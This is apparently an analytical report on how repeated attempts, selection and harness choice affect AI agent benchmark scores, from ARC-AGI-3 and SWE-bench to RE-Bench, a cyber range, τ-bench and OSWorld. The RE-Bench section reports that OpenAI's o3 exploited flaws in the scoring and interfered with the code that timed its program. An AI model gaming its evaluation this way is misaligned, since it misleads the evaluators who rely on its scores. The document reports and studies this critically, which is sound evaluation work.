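The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the 55 semi-private games. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results and the total cost of each run for every reasoning setting. Costs here are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

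| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. During a game, the model writes notes and decides which to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features that OpenAI built for its models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. Astra plays the same games with both harnesses, but it keeps much more of what it has worked out with the second.

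The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. The harness makes a difference of 45 points on the "high" setting and 36 on "max". The 99.9% is also the best of six results, but the lowest was 96.7%, so choosing the best matters little.

Despite the higher scores, the Provider Adapter run cost less than the Standard one at every setting. When Astra solved a game with both harnesses at the same reasoning setting, it used 49% fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter and took less than a third of the time. With the Standard harness, Astra was probably spending much of its effort recovering ideas it had lost between turns.

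Astra also did not win the games by making many attempts. With the Provider Adapter on "max", it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These counts come from the run that scored 98.6%, not the one that scored 99.9%. If moves made before a reset are counted, an agent that uses about half as many actions as the human baseline has little room for failed attempts. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they succeeded. It now finds that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game.

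The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. This figure is closer to a pass@10 than to a single-attempt score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. The semi-private games are harder, so the human single-attempt rate on them is probably lower. Some participants may have given up early, since they had limited time and received $5 for each game they completed.

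The action baseline is also selective, because it leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's action count, but switched to the median after finding that luck could decide the best players' counts. At the same time, it raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, so an agent can make up for a slow level with faster play elsewhere, and a score near 100% does not mean it matched the baseline on every level.

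Astra's results show that an AI system can do very well on an interactive test that penalizes repeated attempts. The games suit planning ahead, though, because they are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Once a model has learned the rules, it can test a plan in its reasoning and expect it to work in the game. In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote maze solvers and models of moving guards, then checked its predictions against what happened on screen. A live website or a customer can respond differently to the same action the second time, so a model cannot rehearse those responses as reliably.

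## Software repair and research engineering: repeating a whole run in a sandbox

A software repository is easier to restore to an earlier state than a live website or a conversation with a customer. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair, draws its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests, called issues, on the code-hosting site GitHub. For each issue, an agent gets a copy of the repository from before the developers resolved it. The agent can read and edit files and run programs, and its final changes form a patch. The evaluator then runs tests the agent has not seen, usually taken from the developers' own fix.

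Anthropic describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a script that reproduced the bug, edited the source code, ran the script again and submitted its patch after 12 steps. Some other runs took more than 100 turns. Each action changes files only in a sandbox, a closed-off copy that the evaluator can delete afterwards. The next run starts from a fresh copy and has the same chance of success as the first. Evaluators can therefore resample such an agentic task like a mathematics question, although each extra sample requires a whole run.

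### 250 runs per issue

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model from 2024. They used SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 issues that each require changes to only one file. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one run each. With 250 runs each, at least one run succeeded on 56% of the issues. The best single-attempt score by any system at the time was 43%.

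Each DeepSeek run cost less than a cent, so 250 runs cost about $1.80 per issue. The researchers also compared five DeepSeek runs with single runs of more expensive models in the same harness.

| Model | Runs per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The comparison favours DeepSeek, because its score is a pass@5 that relies on the benchmark's hidden tests. Brown and colleagues argue that higher pass@k translates directly into better performance where tests can check the work automatically. In a repository, this requires a test that detects the bug before anyone has fixed it. Some teams write that test first, but many bugs reach users because no existing test catches them.

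Unreliable tests are another problem when a model gets many attempts. The researchers found that 11.3% of the issues had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same patch. If a wrong patch has a 2% chance of passing by luck, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 250 such patches will pass. But the results were similar without the issues that had inconsistent tests, so luck explains little of the rise to 56%.

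### Choosing a patch without the hidden tests

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab later built CodeMonkeys, a system that chooses its own patch. The lab tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that human reviewers had judged solvable. For each issue, the model writes ten patches, each with its own test, and can run and revise each pair up to eight times. The system then runs every patch against every test and counts each pass as a vote. The model compares the three patches with the most votes more closely and picks one.

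At least one of the ten patches was correct for 69.8% of the issues, and the submitted patch was correct for 57.4%. The selector therefore missed a correct patch on about 62 of the 500 issues. The whole run cost $2,292, or $4.58 per issue. Writing the tests and making the final choice accounted for a quarter of that, much less than generating the candidates.

Selection has often been too expensive for everyday use. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes a system that used several candidate patches to reach a high score, but the company judged it too costly for its product.

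Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* defends counting several attempts without a selector. Verdent sells a coding agent, and reports that the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 81.2% with three. The paper argues, much as Chen and colleagues did for pass@k, that developers also try again after a failure. But developers only try again if they notice the failure, and they will keep a faulty patch that looks finished.

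### Anthropic's high-compute scores

Anthropic published both kinds of score for several models in 2025. To produce the "high compute" scores for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic says it ran several attempts in parallel and discarded any patch that broke the repository's existing regression tests. An internal scoring model then picked one of the remaining patches. The procedure used no hidden tests, so these are scores after selection, not pass@k.

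The regression tests check that existing features still work but rarely show whether a patch fixes the new issue, so that judgment depended mostly on the scoring model.

| Model | One attempt | High compute | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.3% | 6.6 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 6.9 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 7.5 | 27% |
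| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 4.8 | 21% |

Both scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet cover the 489 problems that ran on Anthropic's systems. Counting the other 11 as failures lowers its single-attempt score to 62.3%, and comparing that figure with 70.3%, which excludes them, would overstate the gain from extra attempts. The two Claude 4 models ran on all 500 problems. Anthropic notes that OpenAI reported its scores on 477. A model that solved 75% of those 477 could score anywhere from 72% to 76% on the full set, depending on the other 23, so a one- or two-point lead between companies means little.

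The gains are large compared with the progress between models. Sonnet 4 with high compute scored three points higher than Sonnet 4.5 with one attempt, although Sonnet 4.5 was released four months later. But Anthropic did not disclose how many attempts it used or what they cost. It also gave no pass@k for the same attempts, which would have shown how many correct patches the scoring model missed.

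Resampling seems to have helped more in mathematics. R&D World lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's AIME score as 61.3%, or 80.0% with parallel sampling. That is a gain of almost 19 points, compared with fewer than seven on SWE-bench. The gains from what one company calls "high compute" can therefore differ greatly between fields, but the number of samples may have differed between the two tests, so the figures don't show that software repair benefits less from the same amount of extra computing.

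Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* calls the presentation of the Claude 4 scores arguably misleading, because users couldn't access the version that produced the higher scores. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) had already said of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that parallel sampling "isn't available in our newly-deployed model". A customer could have run Claude several times and applied the regression tests, but would have needed another scoring model. The criticism is fair for anyone choosing a product, although Anthropic did print the single-attempt scores alongside the higher ones.

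By 2026, Anthropic was reporting the average of repeated single attempts. Its 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 is an average of 25 trials, and its 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview is an average of five. The 82.0% for Sonnet 4.5 appears to be Anthropic's last high-compute score on this benchmark. Resampling soon had little room to raise scores further. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026, at $1.29 per problem, before the company archived the benchmark.

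### Why SWE-bench Verified lost standing

A score of 97% on this benchmark is not easy to interpret. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain point out that the benchmark consists mainly of simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. They also rate the risk of contamination as high, meaning that models may have seen the issues and their fixes in training.

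Epoch AI now rates the benchmark SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that scores 97% must pass most of these, so its solutions must match details that a correct solution doesn't need. Some models may have learned those details from the published fixes, and OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems.

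The harness also affects the score. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher.

### When wrong programs pass the tests

OpenAI's audit concerned tests that reject correct solutions, but tests that accept wrong ones do more harm to resampling. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, works out the maximum accuracy that resampling can reach with such tests.

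Suppose that each attempt at a task has a chance c of being correct and a chance f of being wrong but passing the tests. A system makes up to K attempts and submits the first program that passes. Its chance of submitting a correct program is then

P(correct) = c/(c + f) × [1 − (1 − c − f)^K]

As K grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1 and the chance approaches c/(c + f). More attempts make it more likely that at least one program passes, but not that a passing program is correct.

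Across a set of tasks, the share of wrong programs among those that pass usually rises with K. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. On 50 easy ones, each attempt has a 90% chance of being correct and a 1% chance of being wrong but passing. On 50 hard ones, those chances are 1% and 4%. The last two columns of the table show the score when a correct program earns one point and a wrong one loses either one point or four.

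| Attempts allowed | Tasks that pass | Correct | Wrong | Net, wrong costs 1 | Net, wrong costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 45.5 | 2.5 | 43.0 | 35.5 |
| 2 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 4.4 | 45.6 | 32.2 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 51.7 | 9.6 | 42.1 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 82.1 | 55.9 | 26.2 | 29.7 | −49.0 |
| 100 | 99.7 | 59.4 | 40.3 | 19.1 | −101.9 |

If a benchmark used these tests for grading, its pass@100 would be 99.7%, yet 40 of the 100 submitted programs would be wrong. The easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so nearly all the later passes come from hard tasks, where a passing program is four times as likely to be wrong as right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts are best. If it does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, one attempt is best, even when computing is free.

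Even with unlimited attempts, this model would get only about 59 tasks right. A stronger model that solves 65% of the tasks in a single attempt would beat it, however many attempts the weaker model made. In general, a weaker model cannot catch up if the stronger model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than the share of the weaker model's passing programs that are correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found such cases among real models. They generated at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem, selected those that passed the original tests, and checked them against HumanEval+, which has many more tests. One false pass came from a problem that asked for the positive numbers in a list. The program wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but the original tests contained only whole numbers.

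Weaker models produced false passes more often, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempt. The false passes also tended to be less readable, for example because they ignored the naming style requested in the prompt.

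A better selector can raise the ceiling. For example, a scoring model such as Anthropic's can reject a faulty patch that has passed the regression tests. The experiments also used short functions, older models and tests written by people. When errors did little harm, the best number of attempts was much higher for some models than for others. The general argument does not depend on these details.

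Work in real repositories suggests that the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge can be very large. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues it attempted in open-source projects, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems' ability to carry out long tasks, then reviewed some of the patches by hand and found none that the maintainers could have merged without changes. It counted a patch as mergeable only if it had no failings such as poor documentation or missing tests.

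The patches could still be useful, since a developer might be able to finish one quickly. But if every passing patch had similar failings, running the agent until one passed would not have produced finished work.

### Spreading attempts over many problems

With a fixed budget, the order of attempts also matters. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) compares two ways of working through a large pool of problems. The first keeps trying each problem until it is solved, then moves on to the next. The second, called Reset-and-Discard, makes one attempt at each problem, removes the solved ones and starts another round with the rest.

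Suppose a model solves half the problems in the pool 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Retrying each problem until it is solved would take an average of two attempts for an easy problem and 100 for a hard one, or 51 per problem overall. A budget of 10,000 attempts would therefore solve about 200 problems. If the pool has at least 10,000 problems, Reset-and-Discard would use the same budget to try 10,000 of them once each and would solve about 2,550.

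Meir and colleagues prove that switching after every attempt is the best policy of this kind when nobody knows in advance which problems are hard. They confirmed the savings on several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Lite. The advantage also holds with an imperfect selector, as long as its false-pass and false-rejection rates add up to less than one. False passes still do harm, because the method never returns to a problem once a patch passes.

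A company with a thousand open issues could use this approach directly, but it offers little to a developer who needs one particular bug fixed. That developer can only choose whether to continue a run or start a new one.

### RE-Bench: one long run or many short ones

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) makes that choice part of the evaluation. It has seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering, such as making GPU code run faster or fine-tuning a language model. Each task starts with a working but poor solution, which scores 0. An expert's strong reference solution scores 1, and a better solution can score more than 1.

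An agent with eight hours could make one eight-hour run, four runs of two hours or sixteen runs of half an hour, and only the best score counts. This resembles pass@k, but in most of the tasks the agent can check its score while it works. A user with the same scoring program could therefore pick the best run without an answer key.

For comparison, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. About 82% of the attempts improved on the starting solution, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. The AI agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and their strongest results came from repeated runs of half an hour or two hours.

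| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | the best AI agent scored four times as high as the human experts |
| 8 hours | the human experts scored slightly higher than the best AI agent |
| 32 hours | the human experts scored twice as high as the best AI agent |

The first row favours the agents somewhat, because the human scores at two hours come from people who had planned for eight. The 32-hour comparison helps the humans, because it takes the best of several eight-hour attempts, usually by different experts whose skill varies. METR did not measure what one person would achieve in 32 hours of continuous work.

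The agents' early lead came largely from speed. They could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and one agent wrote a faster GPU program than any of the experts did. If a half-hour run has a 10% chance of finding such an improvement, at least one of sixteen runs will find one 81% of the time. A single eight-hour run would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 81%.

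Anthropic reported a RE-Bench score of about 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, similar to its predecessor's. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs, including all 21 runs of one task. In some cases, o3 interfered with the code that timed its program.

Cheating distorts the result much more when only the best run counts than when the runs are averaged. If one run in ten cheats, a set of sixteen will probably include at least one that does, and a run that cheats successfully will often have the highest score. The scoring program then has the same weakness as a test suite that accepts wrong patches, so an evaluator has to inspect the winning run before recording its score.

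Anthropic also developed its own research tasks, and its system card for Claude 4 lists tests of GPU code, time-series forecasting, language-model training and reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot. METR still includes RE-Bench tasks in the suite it uses to calculate task horizons.

### Do longer runs beat independent repeats?

An agent can learn from its mistakes during a long run, so eight hours of continuous work ought to be worth more than sixteen fresh starts. Whether it is can be checked against a simple prediction. If every attempt is an independent draw from the same range of scores, the best of a attempts beats the best of b others with probability

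P(best of a beats best of b) = a/(a + b)

This is because each of the a + b attempts is equally likely to be the best. An agent with twice as many attempts should therefore win two times out of three, a lead of about 120 Elo points. Each further doubling should add another 120. An agent that learns from its earlier work should gain more than this when its time doubles.

Researchers applied this test in 2026 to a two-week programming contest that AtCoder had held in 2022. The contestants wrote programs that add dots to a grid by completing rectangles, with more points for dots far from the centre. Nobody knows the best possible score, so contestants could keep looking for a better one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each in its own company's coding harness, made five 24-hour runs. Throughout each run, they could submit programs, get scores and revise their work, as the human contestants had.

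Both agents improved quickly for a few hours and then levelled off, although a single run could use up to 100 million tokens. By the end of the 24 hours, they were gaining less from more time than the formula predicts for independent attempts, so two separate 12-hour runs would probably have produced a better result than one 24-hour run. The best human contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days, faster than the formula predicts, and finished well ahead.

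The comparison somewhat favours the humans. The researchers chose the top 10 and top 50 contestants by final position, which favours people who improved late, and the agents had one day instead of two weeks. Neither point affects the finding that the agents' progress slowed, but that finding comes from one contest and ten runs. RE-Bench found a similar pattern with much weaker models, so it is reasonable to test several restarts before paying for one very long run.

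### Three successes in ten on a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which evaluators test attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses one where taking over a company's network requires 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

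The model finished the range in three of ten attempts, so its single-attempt score is 30% and its pass@10 is 100%. A headline that it "finished" the range is correct but reflects only the pass@10. Ten attempts is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the single-attempt rate runs from about 7% to 65%. AISI reported both the number of successes and the number of attempts, so readers can calculate all of these figures.

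Small improvements in the reliability of each step make a large difference over 32 steps. If the steps were equally difficult and independent, a 96.3% success rate on each would give a 30% chance of completing them all. Raising that rate to 98% would increase the chance to 52%.

Which score matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. AISI can reset its range after each run, and the simulated network has no defenders who respond to an attack. Pass@10 is most relevant to an attacker who could fail nine times without anyone noticing. If the first failure would alert the security team, the single-attempt rate is a better guide, though even that may be too high because it was measured without defenders.

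## Web, desktop and customer-service agents: actions that may not be repeatable

Whether evaluators can resample an agent's actions, as they can its answers, depends on where the agent acts. AISI can reset its simulated network after a failed attack, but an online shop cannot do the same for a real order that an agent has mishandled.

In one task from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a fictional customer named Mei Davis has received an order from an online shop. She wants to return a water bottle for a $54.04 refund and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, which would save her $41.64. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If Mei can have only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent should therefore return the bottle, refund her credit card and tell her both amounts. If it submits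 the exchange first, she can no longer get the refund.

In τ-bench, the shop is a private database. The evaluator reloads it, and the next attempt starts from the same order.

If a test copy of the shop runs on a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software), the evaluator can still return it to an earlier state. However, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that saving and restoring such machines takes time and storage. Replaying an agent's actions to reach the same state is unreliable, because the same actions do not always have the same effect.

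In the live shop, the exchange remains in effect. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* that companies often cannot avoid this by copying their systems, because a workspace may hold millions of records under different privacy and access rules. Parallel attempts in a shared system also interfere with one another. When one agent deletes a file, the others lose it too.

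The claim that actions cannot be resampled is therefore true only of the live system. Even there, an agent can sample several candidate actions before choosing one to carry out.

### Eight successes out of eight

Yao and colleagues wrote 115 shop tasks like Mei's and 50 airline tasks. A language model simulates the customer. When the conversation ends, the evaluator compares the database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent's messages contain the required facts. This check is fast and objective, but it misses some errors. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would pass despite breaking the shop's rules.

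*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring consistency, partly because errors can build up over a long conversation. In the original tests, the agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so most of the variation between trials came from the customer's wording.

GPT-4o did best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested in their original paper. It completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks per attempt (pass^1). Its chance of completing the same shop task in all eight attempts (pass^8) was just under 25%.

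If every shop task had the same 61.2% chance of success, pass^8 would be 0.612^8, or about 2%. The measured figure is about twelve times as high because the failures were correlated, meaning that they kept falling on the same tasks. If p is the success rate on a task, pass^k is the average of p^k over all tasks, which is never lower than the average p raised to the power k. For two attempts, the difference is exactly the variance of p between tasks:

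pass^2 = (mean of p)² + variance of p

An agent that always completed a quarter of the tasks and completed each of the others about half the time would have roughly GPT-4o's scores. By contrast, correlated failures lower pass@k, as they did on FrontierMath.

This effect is still strong in Kimi-K3's scores on *E-Bench*, which imply that it completed 58.8% of the tasks in all three attempts, 16.1% in two, 12.7% in one and 12.4% in none. Another attempt at the same task succeeded about 87% of the time after a success but only about 37% of the time after a failure, half the average rate of 74%. GPT-5.5 had a similar spread, completing 83.0% of tasks at least once and 57.6% all three times. A shop that handed each failed request to a new copy of the same agent would therefore gain much less than the average success rate suggests, even if it could undo the first attempt.

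Some repeated failures come from errors in the benchmark. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed conversations and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then corrected. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese successor that tests models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, repairs further invalid tasks and reports results for repaired and unmodified tasks separately. A broken task that no agent can pass lowers pass^1 and pass^8 by the same proportion.

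Agents with similar pass@5 scores, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, can differ greatly in reliability. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) reports that scores on APIFlow-Bench, another test of tool use, span only 7 points by this measure but 44 points when all five attempts must succeed.

Mei has only one conversation with the agent, so the single-attempt success rate on her task matters most to her. Pass^8 is more relevant to the shop, which will receive similar requests many times. Evaluators need a resettable copy to measure either figure, but neither gives the agent credit for a second try. Yao and colleagues did not test self-reflection, in which an agent reviews a failed attempt and starts again, because real agents "only have one chance to serve the user".

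### Ten desktops for one task

OSWorld tests agents that operate an Ubuntu desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each of its 369 tasks starts from a prepared virtual machine. Evaluators commonly leave out eight tasks that need a Google Drive account, which removes some of the tasks that depend on a shared online service.

In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied best-of-n selection to complete runs of Agent S3, an agent from the company Simular. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes this three-step method under its original name, Behavior Best-of-N.

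1. Agent S3 attempts the task up to ten times, each time from the same starting state.
2. A model compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes down what changed. For a click, it gets a close-up of the spot, taken three seconds later, so that it can tell whether the click worked.
3. A judge reads these accounts of all the runs together and picks one, as if answering a multiple-choice question.

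| Models | Runs per task | Average of single runs | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 10 | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 each | | 72.6% |

The judge had no access to the grading scripts, so a user with enough virtual machines could obtain these scores. The top score exceeds the reported human score of 72.36% by less than one task in 361. The researchers also chose that pair of models after comparing eleven combinations on the same benchmark, which slightly favours it.

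In the paper, the ten GPT-5 runs had mixed results on 159 tasks, and the judge picked a successful run on about 125 of them (78.4%). The total score of 69.9% corresponds to about 252 tasks, so all ten runs must have succeeded on about 127 tasks and all failed on about 75. These counts imply a pass^10 (all ten runs succeed) of about 35% and a pass@10 (at least one succeeds) of about 79%. If runs failed independently and had a 62.6% chance of success on every task, the two figures would be about 1% and almost 100%.

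A perfect selector would therefore have raised GPT-5's score by about 17 points, while the judge raised it by seven. A different selector, which rated each run separately, raised GPT-5 Mini's score by less than one point. Most of the difference between the two selectors came from the judge comparing the runs side by side.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues inspected 35 of the judge's choices that the grading scripts had marked wrong. They considered 23 of them acceptable and the other 12 real errors. The scripts had rejected the acceptable ones because they accept only one predefined solution. Counting those 23 as correct raises the score after selection to 76.3%, but the same review would probably raise the single-run score too. In eight of the 12 real errors, the written account was wrong, for example because it missed a minus sign. In the other four, Agent S3 had overwritten correct changes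 made by its own coding tool. The judge tended to choose such runs because they produced longer accounts than runs in which the code did everything in one step.

More varied runs did not always raise the final score. With one run from each of four models, at least one run succeeded on 80.5% of the tasks (pass@4), but the runs the judge chose scored 68.4%. With two runs each from GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, pass@4 was slightly lower, at 79.1%, but the judge's choices scored higher, at 71.6%.

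A single GPT-5 run cost $0.72 on average. If the $0.11 cost of writing an account applies to every run, ten runs with selection cost about $8.33, nearly twelve times as much. With a small, fixed total number of steps, one long run did better than several short ones because the short runs often ended before the task was complete.

The method works well for a spreadsheet or a system setting, because the user can keep the chosen machine and delete the others. It would not work for Mei's refund in the live shop, because the agents on ten virtual machines would all be working on the same order. The first to submit a return or exchange would change the order for the other nine, and choosing the best run afterwards would not undo it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for email, cloud storage and shopping carts.

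Later models reached similar OSWorld scores with much simpler setups. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports 68.7% for an open model with only 9 billion parameters, apparently without selecting among runs. That is close to GPT-5's score with ten runs and a judge. The same paper lists 63.3% for Kimi K2.5 and 62.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Cui and colleagues measured 55.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, with a limit of 50 steps per task. Differences in test conditions can therefore change a score by seven points, about as much as GPT-5 gained from selecting among ten runs.

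All these figures are success rates for whole tasks, so they are not comparable with scores that give partial credit. An agent that got 80% of the way through every task would have a partial score of 80% and a success rate of zero. An agent that found Mei's order, worked out both amounts and then submitted the exchange might earn most of the partial credit, but Mei would not get her refund. Researchers' choice of score also affects any task horizon they calculate from it.

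### Voting before acting

An agent in a live system can choose its next action by voting, without needing a copy of the system. At each step, the model proposes several actions, and the agent carries out only the most common one. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with gpt-oss-120b on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on reproducible test websites, and Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real ones. A second model grouped proposals that meant the same thing before the votes were counted.

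| Proposed actions per step | WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, sampling ten proposals per step added 4.4 points, or about seven tasks, but used almost ten times as many tokens. On the 300 tasks of Online-Mind2Web, voting lowered the agent's score by 7.5 points. Each setting was run only once, but that drop is probably too large to be due to chance.

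Lee and colleagues suspect that votes for a good action were split between similar versions of it, despite the grouping. The most common proposal may also have been wrong at some crucial steps, where more votes would only have reinforced the mistake. Online-Mind2Web tasks had more steps at which this could happen, averaging 17.4 compared with 8 to 12 on WebArena-Lite.

Most steps in Mei's case are routine, such as looking up the order or checking a price, and voting on them adds almost nothing. The choice between a return and an exchange matters most, and voting is a poor way to make it if the model usually overlooks the rule that allows only one.

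Lee and colleagues also had the model act as an arbiter to read the five proposals and choose one. The arbiter raised the Online-Mind2Web score from 20.2% with voting to 27.4%, but on WebArena-Lite it added only 0.4 points. It sometimes hurt results by rejecting a proposal that nearly all the votes supported. In one task, nine of ten proposals agreed on an action that would have led to success, but the arbiter chose another and the run failed.

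Across 495 runs, the agent succeeded 46.9% of the time when the arbiter never overruled a clear majority and 35.0% of the time when it did so at least once. Overruling may not have caused all the extra failures, because longer and harder runs also give the arbiter more chances to overrule.

The best approach was to call the arbiter only when the votes were divided. It scored 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web, using about as many tokens as a vote over five proposals. Both scores use the threshold that worked best on those same tasks, so the WebArena-Lite average over all the thresholds tried, 45.6%, is a safer estimate of what a user would get.

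### Rehearsing the refund without submitting it

Voting compares actions but doesn't predict their results. Li and colleagues tested a way to predict the results of whole sequences of actions without changing the real system.

When the agent proposes an action, a simulator looks up relevant facts in the real system with read-only tools. It can make at most six queries, and it can run Python code to work out exactly what the system would return. The agent then continues as if it had carried out the action. After several simulated runs, the model picks the one that looks most likely to be correct. The published score is how often the chosen run succeeds in the real test environment.

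In Mei's case, the simulator could read the order, find the price of the bottle and look up the rule on returns. It could then predict that the shop would refuse a return after an exchange, so the agent would learn of the problem before making the exchange.

Each query can depend on the previous answer, which greatly reduces the number of reads needed. Suppose the deciding fact lies at the end of three lookups, with ten possible records at each. Following the lookups in order takes at most four reads. A simulator that had to choose all its reads in advance would face 1,000 possible paths, and Li and colleagues prove that it would need close to 1,000 reads to be reliable.

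| Model | Shop tasks, 1 imagined run | Shop tasks, 16 | Airline tasks, 1 | Airline tasks, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 89.5% | 62.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 77.2% | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 63.2% | 79.8% | 66.0% | 76.0% |

With 16 imagined runs instead of one, the average success rate on τ-bench, AppWorld (tasks in nine simulated everyday apps) and OfficeBench (office work) rose from 48.2% to 67.0%. The success rate of an older method, which predicts each result in one go from a fixed description of the system, rose from 13.2% to 22.8%.

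The 19-point gain is measured against a single imagined run, not an agent that acts directly and sees the real results, so some of it may only make up for errors in the simulation. The scores also stayed below those of best-of-n selection with real copies of the environment. Predicting each result four times and combining the predictions narrowed that gap, and removing the Python tool widened it. Long office tasks remained difficult, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro improving from 12.5% to only 23.2% on tasks that span three applications.

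A rehearsal is most reliable when the answer is already stored. A simulator has to predict how Mei will respond when told she can have only a refund or an exchange, because no database contains her next message. If she responds differently, the chosen plan may no longer fit. A busy shop could also sell out of the cheapest office chair between the rehearsal and the real exchange.

### Checking the result and trying again

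After a real action, the agent can still check the outcome any number of times, provided that the checks change nothing. Checking is usually easier than doing the task. To see whether Mei's return went through, a checker only needs to open the order page and read the status, the item and the refund method.

The checker built by Cui and colleagues starts with the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. If these are not enough to judge the run, it looks at earlier screenshots and then inspects the computer directly. On runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld-Verified, it agreed with human graders 92.9% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the best earlier method. Taking a majority vote over several checks of the same finished run improved its accuracy further. Because the checks only read the computer's state, they could all use one virtual machine without a reset.

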